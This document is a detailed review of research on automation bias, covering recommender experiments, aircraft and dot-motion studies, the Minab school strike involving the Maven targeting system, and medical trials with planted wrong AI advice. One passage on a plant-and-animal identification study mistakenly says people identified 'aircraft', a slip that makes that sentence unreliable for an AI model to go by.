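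A second experiment used the same baseball task with 62 new participants, none of whom could customise the aid. Half read that the aid averaged 18 points and that its data contained no known errors, and they saw settings that emphasised statistics most people consider useful. The others read that it averaged 12 points and that its data contained errors and omissions, and they saw settings that emphasised statistics most people consider unhelpful. In fact, the aid gave everyone the same mix of good and poor advice and still averaged 15 points. The information had a large effect on expectations, with the first group expecting an average of 16.5 points from each prediction and the second expecting 10.8.

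To estimate the effect of expectations on acceptance, Solomon used the random assignment as an instrumental variable. This is something that changes the suspected cause, here expectations, but has no other influence on the outcome. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect of expectations = difference in acceptance between the groups ÷ difference in expectations between the groups

People's general trust in computers should not distort this estimate, because random assignment tends to spread trusting and wary people evenly across the groups. Solomon used two-stage least squares, a fuller version of this method that also accounts for the quality of each recommendation.

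Solomon combined three questions about expectations into one scale, on which the groups were 1.36 units apart. Each unit raised agreement with the aid's choice of winner by 8.7 percentage points, so the gap between the groups amounts to about 12 percentage points. The estimates imply that someone with average expectations would accept about 87% of the good advice and 64% of the poor advice, a d′ of about 0.77. People with higher expectations also earned slightly more points, because two-thirds of the advice was good.

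The estimate is sound only if the information affected acceptance solely by changing expectations. The settings may have also affected it in another way, because they drew attention to particular statistics, which could have changed how strong the case for the recommended team looked once the advice appeared. Solomon, however, finds it hard to think of any way the information could have affected acceptance other than through expectations. The experiment also can't show whether the stated average, the description of the data or the settings mattered most, because Solomon varied all three together to make the effect as strong as possible.

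Solomon calls the result an expectations bias, but it is sensible to accept more advice from an aid that averages 18 points than from one that averages 12. These participants went wrong only because they were given false information, so the finding is better evidence that aids need accurate descriptions than that people judge advice irrationally.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations as one possible remedy for automation bias. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had more favourable attitudes to AI or if a correction took extra effort. The finding about attitudes is only a correlation, so Solomon's much smaller experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

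### Choosing exercises with and without an aid

The baseball simulator was fake, and all participants in the baseball experiments used it. For the third experiment, Solomon built a working system that recommended exercise activities and included a group who chose activities without it.

The 148 participants each chose activities to suit ten sets of preferences. Solomon had assigned these preferences, so choices that would normally be a matter of taste could be scored objectively. One set might award 30 points for an activity that was fun, 20 for one that was light on cardio, 15 for one that needed few people, 10 for one that was convenient and 5 for one that was easy. Bowling would earn 55 points, because online workers had rated it as fun, light on cardio and easy, but also as inconvenient and better in a group. The maximum was always 80, and participants earned more money for more points.

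One aided group used controls to set how intense and sociable the activity should be and which muscles it should work, then ranked these features by importance to get five suggestions. A second group had no controls and saw five suggestions that people in a pilot study had generated for the same preferences. A third group saw both kinds of list. The suggestions were about equally good in all three groups, worth 45 to 46 points on average.

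The aid made no difference to people's scores. Unaided participants averaged about 53 points a round, and each aided group came within a point of that. Yet even in the groups that saw only five suggestions, the best one was worth about 65 points on average. Always choosing it would have beaten the unaided average by about 12 points, while choosing from the list at random would have scored below that average. Aided participants seem to have judged the suggestions well enough to avoid the worst ones, but not well enough to improve their scores.

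The list influenced their choices. In the group without controls, people whose suggestions were worth ten points more on average made choices worth about four points more. The recommender drew those suggestions at random from the pilot study, so this difference can't be due to some users being better at adjusting the settings.

The controls also fit the task poorly. One set the muscle group, which earned no points. Another treated fun and convenience as near opposites, because sociable activities such as whitewater rafting tend to be hard to arrange. A user assigned to prefer both could not ask for them directly. A recommender that matched the scoring more closely might have helped people do better than they did alone.

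To support the claim that judging advice is a separate skill, Solomon cites an experiment in which people did do better with an aid. *Improving Decision-making Performance through Argumentation* (Introne and Iandoli, 2014) tested Pendo, a program that helps people weigh and combine evidence about housing market trends. Pendo improved predictions on average, but people's performance with it was unrelated to their performance without it. Because Pendo helps users work through the evidence, the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people judge a finished recommendation.

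### Customising and clarity in the exercise experiment

People who set the controls themselves had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing something from the aid's list as people without controls, almost the same factor as in the baseball experiment. Participants who saw both lists chose an activity from their own list in 67% of rounds and from the other list in 37%. Both figures include the 27% of rounds in which the chosen activity was on both lists. Solomon had hoped that the second list would make people more critical of their own, but they accepted suggestions from their own list about as often as people who saw no other list.

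The exercise experiment shows that the effect also occurs when the controls work, but working controls give people a reason to prefer the result. The customised suggestions were based on preferences people had just entered, whereas Solomon deliberately did not explain how the recommender produced the others. A careful user might well favour suggestions whose origin was clear, even though the two lists were equally good. The dummy controls in the baseball experiment are therefore stronger evidence that customising itself makes people readier to accept advice.

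After the last round, participants rated on five-point scales how well they understood why the aid made its suggestions, how much sense the suggestions made and how clear the logic was. Each additional point on these scales was associated with 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of choosing a suggested activity. Solomon calls this a transparency bias, but acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether clarity causes acceptance.

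The link could easily run the other way, with participants' experience of using the suggestions shaping their clarity ratings. Unlike in the baseball experiments, participants saw their score after every round, so those who did well with the suggestions had reason both to keep following them and to say afterwards that they made sense. People who generally trust decision aids also gave higher clarity ratings (correlations of about 0.43 to 0.45) and chose more of the suggestions, but the regressions on clarity do not control for this trust. The ratings measure only how clear the aid seemed, since Solomon did not test whether anyone understood how it worked.

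### Later evidence on control over an aid

Nobody appears to have repeated Solomon's baseball experiment, but several later studies are relevant. The closest is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), in which 180 people chose whether to rely on a model's predictions. When they could adjust the predictions within limits, 73.9% relied on the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference (63.9% against 60.2%), which is a reason to doubt that clarity alone makes people accept advice. But participants were choosing whether to use the model at all, so the experiment does not show whether being able to adjust predictions leads people to accept more of a model's mistakes.

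*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters made fewer changes to a program's forecasts when they could choose its model and settings. Fewer changes could mean either that choosing these improved the forecasts or that it made people less critical of them.

UBC News' *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018) describes a study in which online shoppers received biased recommendations. Shoppers who had entered no search criteria, and who saw what the site called popular products, were more likely than others to look for alternatives beyond the first few pages. Entering criteria seems to have made people less likely to keep looking, which resembles customisation bias. But, as in the exercise experiment, the groups also had different information about where the recommendations came from.

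*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise AI companions and similar systems, speculates that customisation may inflate trust, especially if users take customisation as a sign that the system is reliable. But some participants customised their AI to make it less like a companion and more like a tool.

All of Solomon's participants were new to the aid they used. In the exercise experiment, people who saw only their own customised suggestions accepted more of them over the first several rounds and then gradually fewer, so the effect of customising may wear off. Solomon gives the example of DxPlain, a program that suggests diagnoses and lets doctors emphasise parts of a patient's record. A doctor might use such a program for years, and Solomon thinks long experience could either weaken these biases or strengthen them as experts come to rely on mental shortcuts.

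## Identifying aircraft from unclear pictures

Participants in Solomon's baseball experiments had a clear table of statistics to compare with the advice, but someone looking at an unclear picture has much less to compare with an aid's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people handle advice in this situation. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

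Respondents learned to tell the two aircraft apart by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, then practised on five pictures with feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten more pictures. They had ten seconds for each of the first five, which hid features only partly, and seven seconds for each of the last five, which hid one feature completely. After giving a first answer, respondents usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

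The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be right, so about half of them were. Such advice is worthless on a question with two possible answers, but nothing in the descriptions indicated this.

Respondents changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. This understates how often they switched when the advice contradicted them, because about half the recommendations agreed with their first answer. With AI advice, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder pictures. The effect was small, perhaps because even the easier pictures were hard for them. In practice rounds, with unlimited time and nothing hidden, they got only 53% right, barely better than guessing. The harder pictures always came last, so tiredness or familiarity with the aid could have contributed to the extra switching.

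People's practice scores are better evidence that uncertainty matters. Respondents who got every practice picture wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. People also switched slightly more often when the survey described the aid as well tested, much as higher expectations led Solomon's participants to accept more advice.

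Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI. They estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after 20% of its recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is only a mistake when the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how readily people accept advice rather than how much they over-rely on it. The 16% estimate is also based on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for people who did badly during practice are more relevant to whether people can tell good advice from bad. In that group, about half of the switches led to the right answer among those with little AI background, compared with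 nearly 70% among those with the most.

### West Point cadets and the public

The earlier survey tested the general public, who don't usually identify aircraft as part of their work. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

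The cadets changed their answer after 14% of recommendations, compared with 23% for the public. Kahn and colleagues measured commission errors using only cases where the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, which respondents could see well enough to check the answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimate that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

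Those rates include cases where the person had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the public 52%. If they did about as well on the easier test pictures, cadets who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one about a tenth of the time, and members of the public about a third. The difference between the groups may therefore be larger than it looks.

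It is less clear that the cadets were more discerning, because people who rarely change their minds will follow little wrong advice even if they judge it poorly. To rule out this explanation, we would need to know how often each group accepted right advice that contradicted their own answer. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of the easier trials with AI advice. But the advice was right in only about half of those trials, so this would mean that people rejected about 90% of the right advice. The figure makes sense only if it includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

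Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the aid as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. This is one sign of better judgment among the cadets. But in this experiment, advice from an aid described as well tested was no more likely to be right than other advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. After controlling for group, they found that people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and 43% were men. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before chatbots became widely used.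 Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

### An aid that is only useful on hard cases

Participants in the aircraft studies didn't know how accurate the aid was, so it is hard to say how much they should have relied on it. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by telling people the aid's accuracy. Their participants, psychology students in Sydney, watched dots drift across a screen and judged whether a subset was moving left or right. On easy trials, the subset was 20% or 25% of the dots, and people were right about 95% of the time. On hard trials, it was only 1% or 2%, and people were right just over half the time.

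In their second experiment, 162 students could press a key to get a recommendation one second later. They knew the recommendation was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard trials. The best policy was therefore to ignore the aid on easy trials and follow it on every hard one. The table compares this policy with the alternatives, using the students' accuracy in training as their unaided accuracy on hard trials.

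| | Easy trials right | Hard trials right | All trials right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide alone | 95% | 53% | 74% |
| Always follow the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow the aid on hard trials only | 95% | 70% | about 83% |
| What the students did | 95% | 61% | 78% |

The students got roughly half of the improvement that the aid made possible. They used it on the right trials but not often enough. On hard trials, students who had practised on hard ones asked for advice 40% of the time, and those who had practised only on easy ones asked 30% of the time. Both groups asked on 8% of easy trials. When students decided alone on hard trials, they were right 59% of the time. That figure may be as high as it is because they asked for help when they could see least, but it is still well below 70%.

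Liang and colleagues then told some students that following the aid on hard trials was the best strategy, and showed them after each block how much better they would have done with it. These students asked for advice on 56% of hard trials and got 65% right, compared with 47% and 63% for students without the hint. Neither difference was statistically significant. The payment scheme may have weakened the effect, because students needed to score above 65% in only two of six blocks to earn the bonus for hard trials. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students may also have kept trying on their own because they hoped to improve with practice.

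Students who asked for advice on hard trials, where they couldn't see the dots' direction, had almost no discernment. They followed the advice at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong. On easy trials, where they could see the direction, the same students had high discernment, accepting nearly all the right advice and rejecting much of the wrong advice. Their wrong answers on hard trials would count as commission errors, but they would have made fewer mistakes overall by following the aid more.

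### Showing how sure the AI is

The dot-motion aid was equally reliable on every trial, but the confidence of most AI systems varies between answers. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing people this confidence helps. They asked 201 people to identify 32 pictures of plants and animals by choosing from six labels. People answered alone, then answered again after seeing the labels ranked by an AI. About half also saw the probability the AI gave each label, as a number and a coloured bar.

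People identified the aircraft correctly 36% of the time alone, 52% with the AI's ranking, and 57% when they also saw the probabilities. The AI's top choice was right 59% of the time, so the probabilities brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's but not above it. Seeing the probabilities hardly changed people's confidence in their answers (58% with them and 56% without), so their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

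The improvement could have come from people taking the AI's top choice more often rather than getting better at spotting its mistakes. The gain was also larger for plants (seven percentage points), which they knew little about, than for animals (four points). Someone who can't tell one fern from another should take the AI's top choice even at a probability of 30%, as long as every other label has a lower one. A low probability helps people improve on the AI only if they have information it lacks. This may be part of why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from showing people an AI's confidence.

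### Weak evidence or less scrutiny

People may rely more on an aid when a picture is unclear because they sensibly take into account how little they can see. Suppose someone thinks an aircraft is friendly, but an aid says it is an enemy. The aid is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the person's. If the person was 95% sure, the chance that the aircraft is friendly falls only to 89%, so they should keep their answer. If they were 55% sure, it falls to 34%, so they should switch. Someone who always chose the more likely answer would rely on the aid much more for unclear pictures and would often accept its wrong answers.

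Alternatively, people may look less carefully because they expect the aid to do the work, and so miss evidence they would have noticed without it. This fits the flight simulator results, in which students with an aid missed events that students without one nearly always caught. Both explanations predict a high rate of commission errors on unclear pictures, but only the second predicts that people will overlook things they could have seen.

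The aircraft studies are poorly suited to testing whether people look less carefully when they have an automated aid, because respondents had to study each picture and commit to an answer before any advice appeared. When they gave up a right answer, they probably trusted their own judgment too little or the aid too much. People might look far less in a control room where the recommendation comes up first.

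In their first two experiments, one with moving dots and one with mammograms, Liang and colleagues showed the advice at the same time as the picture. On easy trials, the students did no worse with the advice than without it, so they evidently kept looking at the pictures. On hard trials, they got about 60% right when advice appeared and would have got 70% by always following it. Neither result suggests they had stopped thinking for themselves, but they knew the aid was wrong 30% of the time and had little else to do, which may have made them less likely to rely on it.

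Other evidence suggests that people use advice differently. In *Is it auto or manual?*, a later pair of dot-motion experiments, response times revealed at least two groups. Some people quickly agreed with the aid, while others took longer and tried to combine its advice with what they saw. Quick agreement is sensible on hard trials, where further looking gains little, but harmful if it carries over to easy ones. When the aid's accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, people asked for advice more often on easy trials, where they were right about 95% of the time by themselves, so weak evidence can't explain the increase. They may have wanted to save effort or to test the aid on trials where they knew the answer, as Liang and colleagues suspect some of their students did.

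In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a simulated air traffic control task. They used a computational model to estimate how far people treat an aid as an adviser and how far it triggers their responses directly. People made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid, so its mistakes caused some errors that they would not otherwise have made.

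### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other estimates are higher. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. Officials said it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

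Reports disagree about what caused the strike on an Iranian school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who attributed it to human error. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays this in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes further than the officials, who named AI as only one of several causes. Other press reports mention ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

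Whether automation bias played a part depends on what other information the people who approved the strike had access to. An intelligence analyst had noted in 2019 that the site, once a naval facility, had changed. But The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that nobody saw the note because the military's systems did not share information. If the approvers had only the old classification and old images, they had no evidence against the recommendation, and people using the same files without AI could have made the same mistake. Automation bias is much more plausible if they saw a warning and went ahead, or didn't open a recent image that was easily available.

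Investigators would therefore need records of what Maven displayed, including its confidence level and the age of its images, as well as what each person opened and how long they spent on it. They would also need to know how the same people handled other recommendations. The Decoder reports that roughly 1,000 targets were suggested on the first day. One disastrous approval among so many doesn't show how many other wrong recommendations people caught, or whether they would have caught this one with more time. A direct test would give comparable analysts the same file, some with Maven's recommendation and some without, and compare how many approve the strike. If approval is just as common without the recommendation, the error came from the intelligence rather than from how people responded to the AI.

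Maven's general accuracy cannot replace these data. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures would be a strong reason not to defer to Maven when identifying objects, but they are old, and recognising a building in an image is different from knowing that it has become a school.

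David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If so, automation bias would still be possible, since it occurs only when a person has a decision to make, and the person would not necessarily be at fault. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the strike in a series of US targeting errors that includes a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from procedures that tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. Investigators would need the orders, staffing levels and time limits in force that day to know whether the approvers neglected to check the target or had no realistic chance to do so.

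## Medical diagnosis with wrong recommendations

Medical researchers can give doctors old cases with known outcomes and control the advice that comes with them, whereas nobody can rerun the Minab decision without Maven. Some researchers have deliberately planted wrong advice, and others have used mistakes made by a working AI.

### Mammograms with planted mistakes

Radiologists rate mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, on a scale called BI-RADS. A 1 means that nothing looks abnormal, and a 5 means that cancer is very likely. The rating helps determine whether the woman needs further tests, but it isn't a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside ratings that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten of these were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to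 trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of three groups of radiologists with different levels of experience. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. The groups did about equally well when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half the ratings wrong.

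A radiologist who gave a wrong rating when shown wrong advice had either copied the advice or picked a third category. The inexperienced group therefore accepted at most 80% of the wrong advice, and they accepted 80% of the right advice. If they never picked a third category, their d′ was about zero. The very experienced group accepted 82% of the right advice and at most 55% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of at least 0.8. Experience seems to have made radiologists better at telling right advice from wrong, not just less willing to accept advice, although the very experienced group had only five people.

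It is harder to say how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy, because nobody rated the mammograms without advice. Some of the errors would have happened anyway, and correct advice probably prevented others.

### Cancers that a working AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied how readers responded to a commercial AI's real mistakes. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with the AI, which marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

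For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the AI. These misses are omission errors, since the AI had failed to mark the right spot. On the false alarms, where the AI marked harmless areas, readers still did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of the women compared with 21% when reading alone.

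One possible reason is that the marks came with scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when they read it without the AI, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

Readers may also have become less inclined to call women back in the second round, whatever the AI marked. That would lower both sensitivity and false alarms, like a change in criterion. Everyone read without the AI first, so the experiment can't rule this out. But recalls fell more for the cancers the AI missed (32 percentage points) than for the false alarms (18 points), which suggests that the absence of an AI mark also influenced readers.

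Taib and colleagues also tracked readers' eye movements. On the cancers the AI missed, readers paused on parts of the image 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to this reduced search. But a 6% drop in pauses seems too small to explain why readers caught barely half as many of these cancers with the AI. They may have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw because the AI had not marked it. If people do search less when the AI marks nothing, they should also have searched less on healthy mammograms that it left unmarked. Taib and colleagues saw no such change, but there were only six of these cases.

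### Why a diagnosis is hard to check

A BI-RADS rating, unlike a path through a maze, takes as much work to check as to produce, because the radiologist has to read the mammogram either way. The aid therefore saves little or no time for a radiologist who checks every rating properly, and one who skims to save time catches fewer mistakes.

Pathologists estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and their estimates vary a great deal. Counting the cells would be more accurate, but it takes too long for routine use (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). Tumour cells can be much larger than the inflammatory cells around them, so a small number of them can fill much of the picture. A pathologist who sees an AI's figure of 40% and thinks it looks more like 25% has no quick way to check which is right.

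The effort of checking also depends on the aid's error. A reader can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but has to search the whole image to notice a missed cancer. This may be partly why missed cancers did more harm than false alarms in Taib's experiment. False alarms can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when reading alone but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times.

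A radiologist who wrongly accepts an AI's all-clear may not learn of the mistake for years, and even then it may be unclear whether anyone could have seen the cancer at the time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, using 39 months of follow-up to determine which women had cancer. By that standard, the first radiologist to read each mammogram had caught 44% of the cancers and the AI caught 54%. Some of the missed cancers were probably not yet visible.

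Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call automation bias weak when people don't look at readily available evidence against the advice, and strong when they know about that evidence and follow the advice anyway. The effort of checking is a natural explanation for the weak form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Skitka and others, who argued that effort and attention matter more than faith in computers when information is hard to obtain. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in diagnostic tasks that people did without distractions. A radiologist can apparently make the same kind of error as the students in the flight simulator, even without a second task like managing a joystick.

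The two forms are hard to tell apart in mammogram reading. The contrary evidence is on the screen, but a reader may not notice it, or may notice it without recognising what it means.

### Changing an answer and shifting an estimate

When an answer is a number, advice can move it part of the way towards the recommended value instead of replacing it. Anchoring is this tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has seen. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring and automation bias in one experiment.

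In one study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate shown next to each. The AI was a working program, accurate on about half the images and often badly off on the rest. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of genetic test. They recorded automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's estimate with AI help was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

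For anchoring, they fitted a regression that predicts the second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's figure. Leaving out its constant term, the result was

second estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's figure

An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a recommendation of 40% would move to about 29%. If the true figure was 20%, this counts as automation bias because the expert has crossed the 25% threshold. An expert who first estimated 50% and then saw a recommendation of 80% would move to about 63%. This shift is larger, but it counts only as anchoring because both estimates are above 25%. Anchoring can therefore cause automation bias, as well as errors that a count of changed answers would miss.

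Moving an estimate towards advice can make it more accurate. If an expert's guess is ten points too high and the AI's is ten points too low, the average is right. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally reasonable, and that people usually give it only about 30%. The experts gave the AI's figure 74% of the weight when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 30% when it was further away. They seem to have been able to tell better advice from worse, but they could not ignore bad advice altogether.

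These weights are probably too high, however, because no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert whose first estimate was far off would tend to do better on a second look anyway, and so would move towards accurate AI advice without being influenced by it. This would inflate the weight on good advice in particular, making the experts seem better at telling good advice from bad than they really are. Some of the 38 changed answers may also be due to ordinary inconsistency between the two rounds.

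Whether the AI helped depends on the measure. In 38 cases, experts moved their estimate from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice, and the reverse happened after correct advice in 29. Yet their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. For a laboratory deciding whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA to test, an estimate on the correct side of the threshold may matter more than a smaller average error.

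The countdown did not make automation bias more common, with 19 cases in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (28 points against 19), but there were too few cases to be sure of the difference. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure (0.48 against 0.41). This could be a sensible response, since they were less accurate alone when they had to hurry.

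More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's figure and 1 means adopting it, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. Reliance also fell by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, but rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence in the second. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI rely on it more, but moving closer to the AI's figure could equally make people feel surer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* fits the second explanation. When trainee radiologists changed only their confidence after seeing an AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI over their first judgment.

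Other researchers distinguish automation bias from anchoring differently. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. They defined automation bias as following a wrong AI rating seen first (36.1% of such cases), and anchoring as revising a correct first rating towards a wrong AI rating (33.9%).

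Pesapane's team uses "anchoring" for something close to what Rosbach's team calls automation bias. Their figures, 34% and 7%, are also closer than they look because they have different denominators. Pesapane's 34% is 61 such revisions out of the 180 wrong ratings that came after a first reading, while Rosbach's 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. As a share of all assessments, Pesapane's figure would be about 10% (61 of 600).

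Pesapane's team suggests that radiologists read each image before seeing the AI's rating. Their results give little reason to think this would help much, since radiologists made mistakes almost as often when they saw the rating after reading the image.

### Physicians with altered ChatGPT advice

Radiologists and pathologists mostly judge images. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether wrong AI recommendations also mislead doctors who work from a written case history, even after the doctors have been trained to use AI. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

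Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other group. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

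The doctors who graded the answers didn't know which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, picking the best diagnosis and proposing next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the choice of the best diagnosis alone, the two groups averaged 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

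These are averages over all six patients, but the advice was wrong for only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points for each patient it concerned, and by about 37 points on the choice of diagnosis. The course didn't fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may have helped, but everyone had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

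The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether the flawed advice was worse than none. In a related trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. With a gain that large, even advice that is wrong half the time might be better than none. But physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in the first trial and 71.4% in the Pakistan trial, so the scores are not directly comparable.

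Physicians don't always gain so much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, so the physicians who had it must have passed up a lot of good advice. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

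*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong recommendations. All 72 physicians in the trial could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained planted errors for three of six patients. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

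The physicians may have done better without looking at the advice more critically. The traffic light gave them new information, and they could have simply ignored any recommendation with a red light. They then had to judge the light as well, as Solomon's argument about a second program implies. The light is also likely to work better on planted errors than on real ones. Other models can easily disagree with a mistake that someone has put into a good recommendation, but they may well repeat one that a model made by itself, because the models learned from much the same material.

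### From planted errors to clinics

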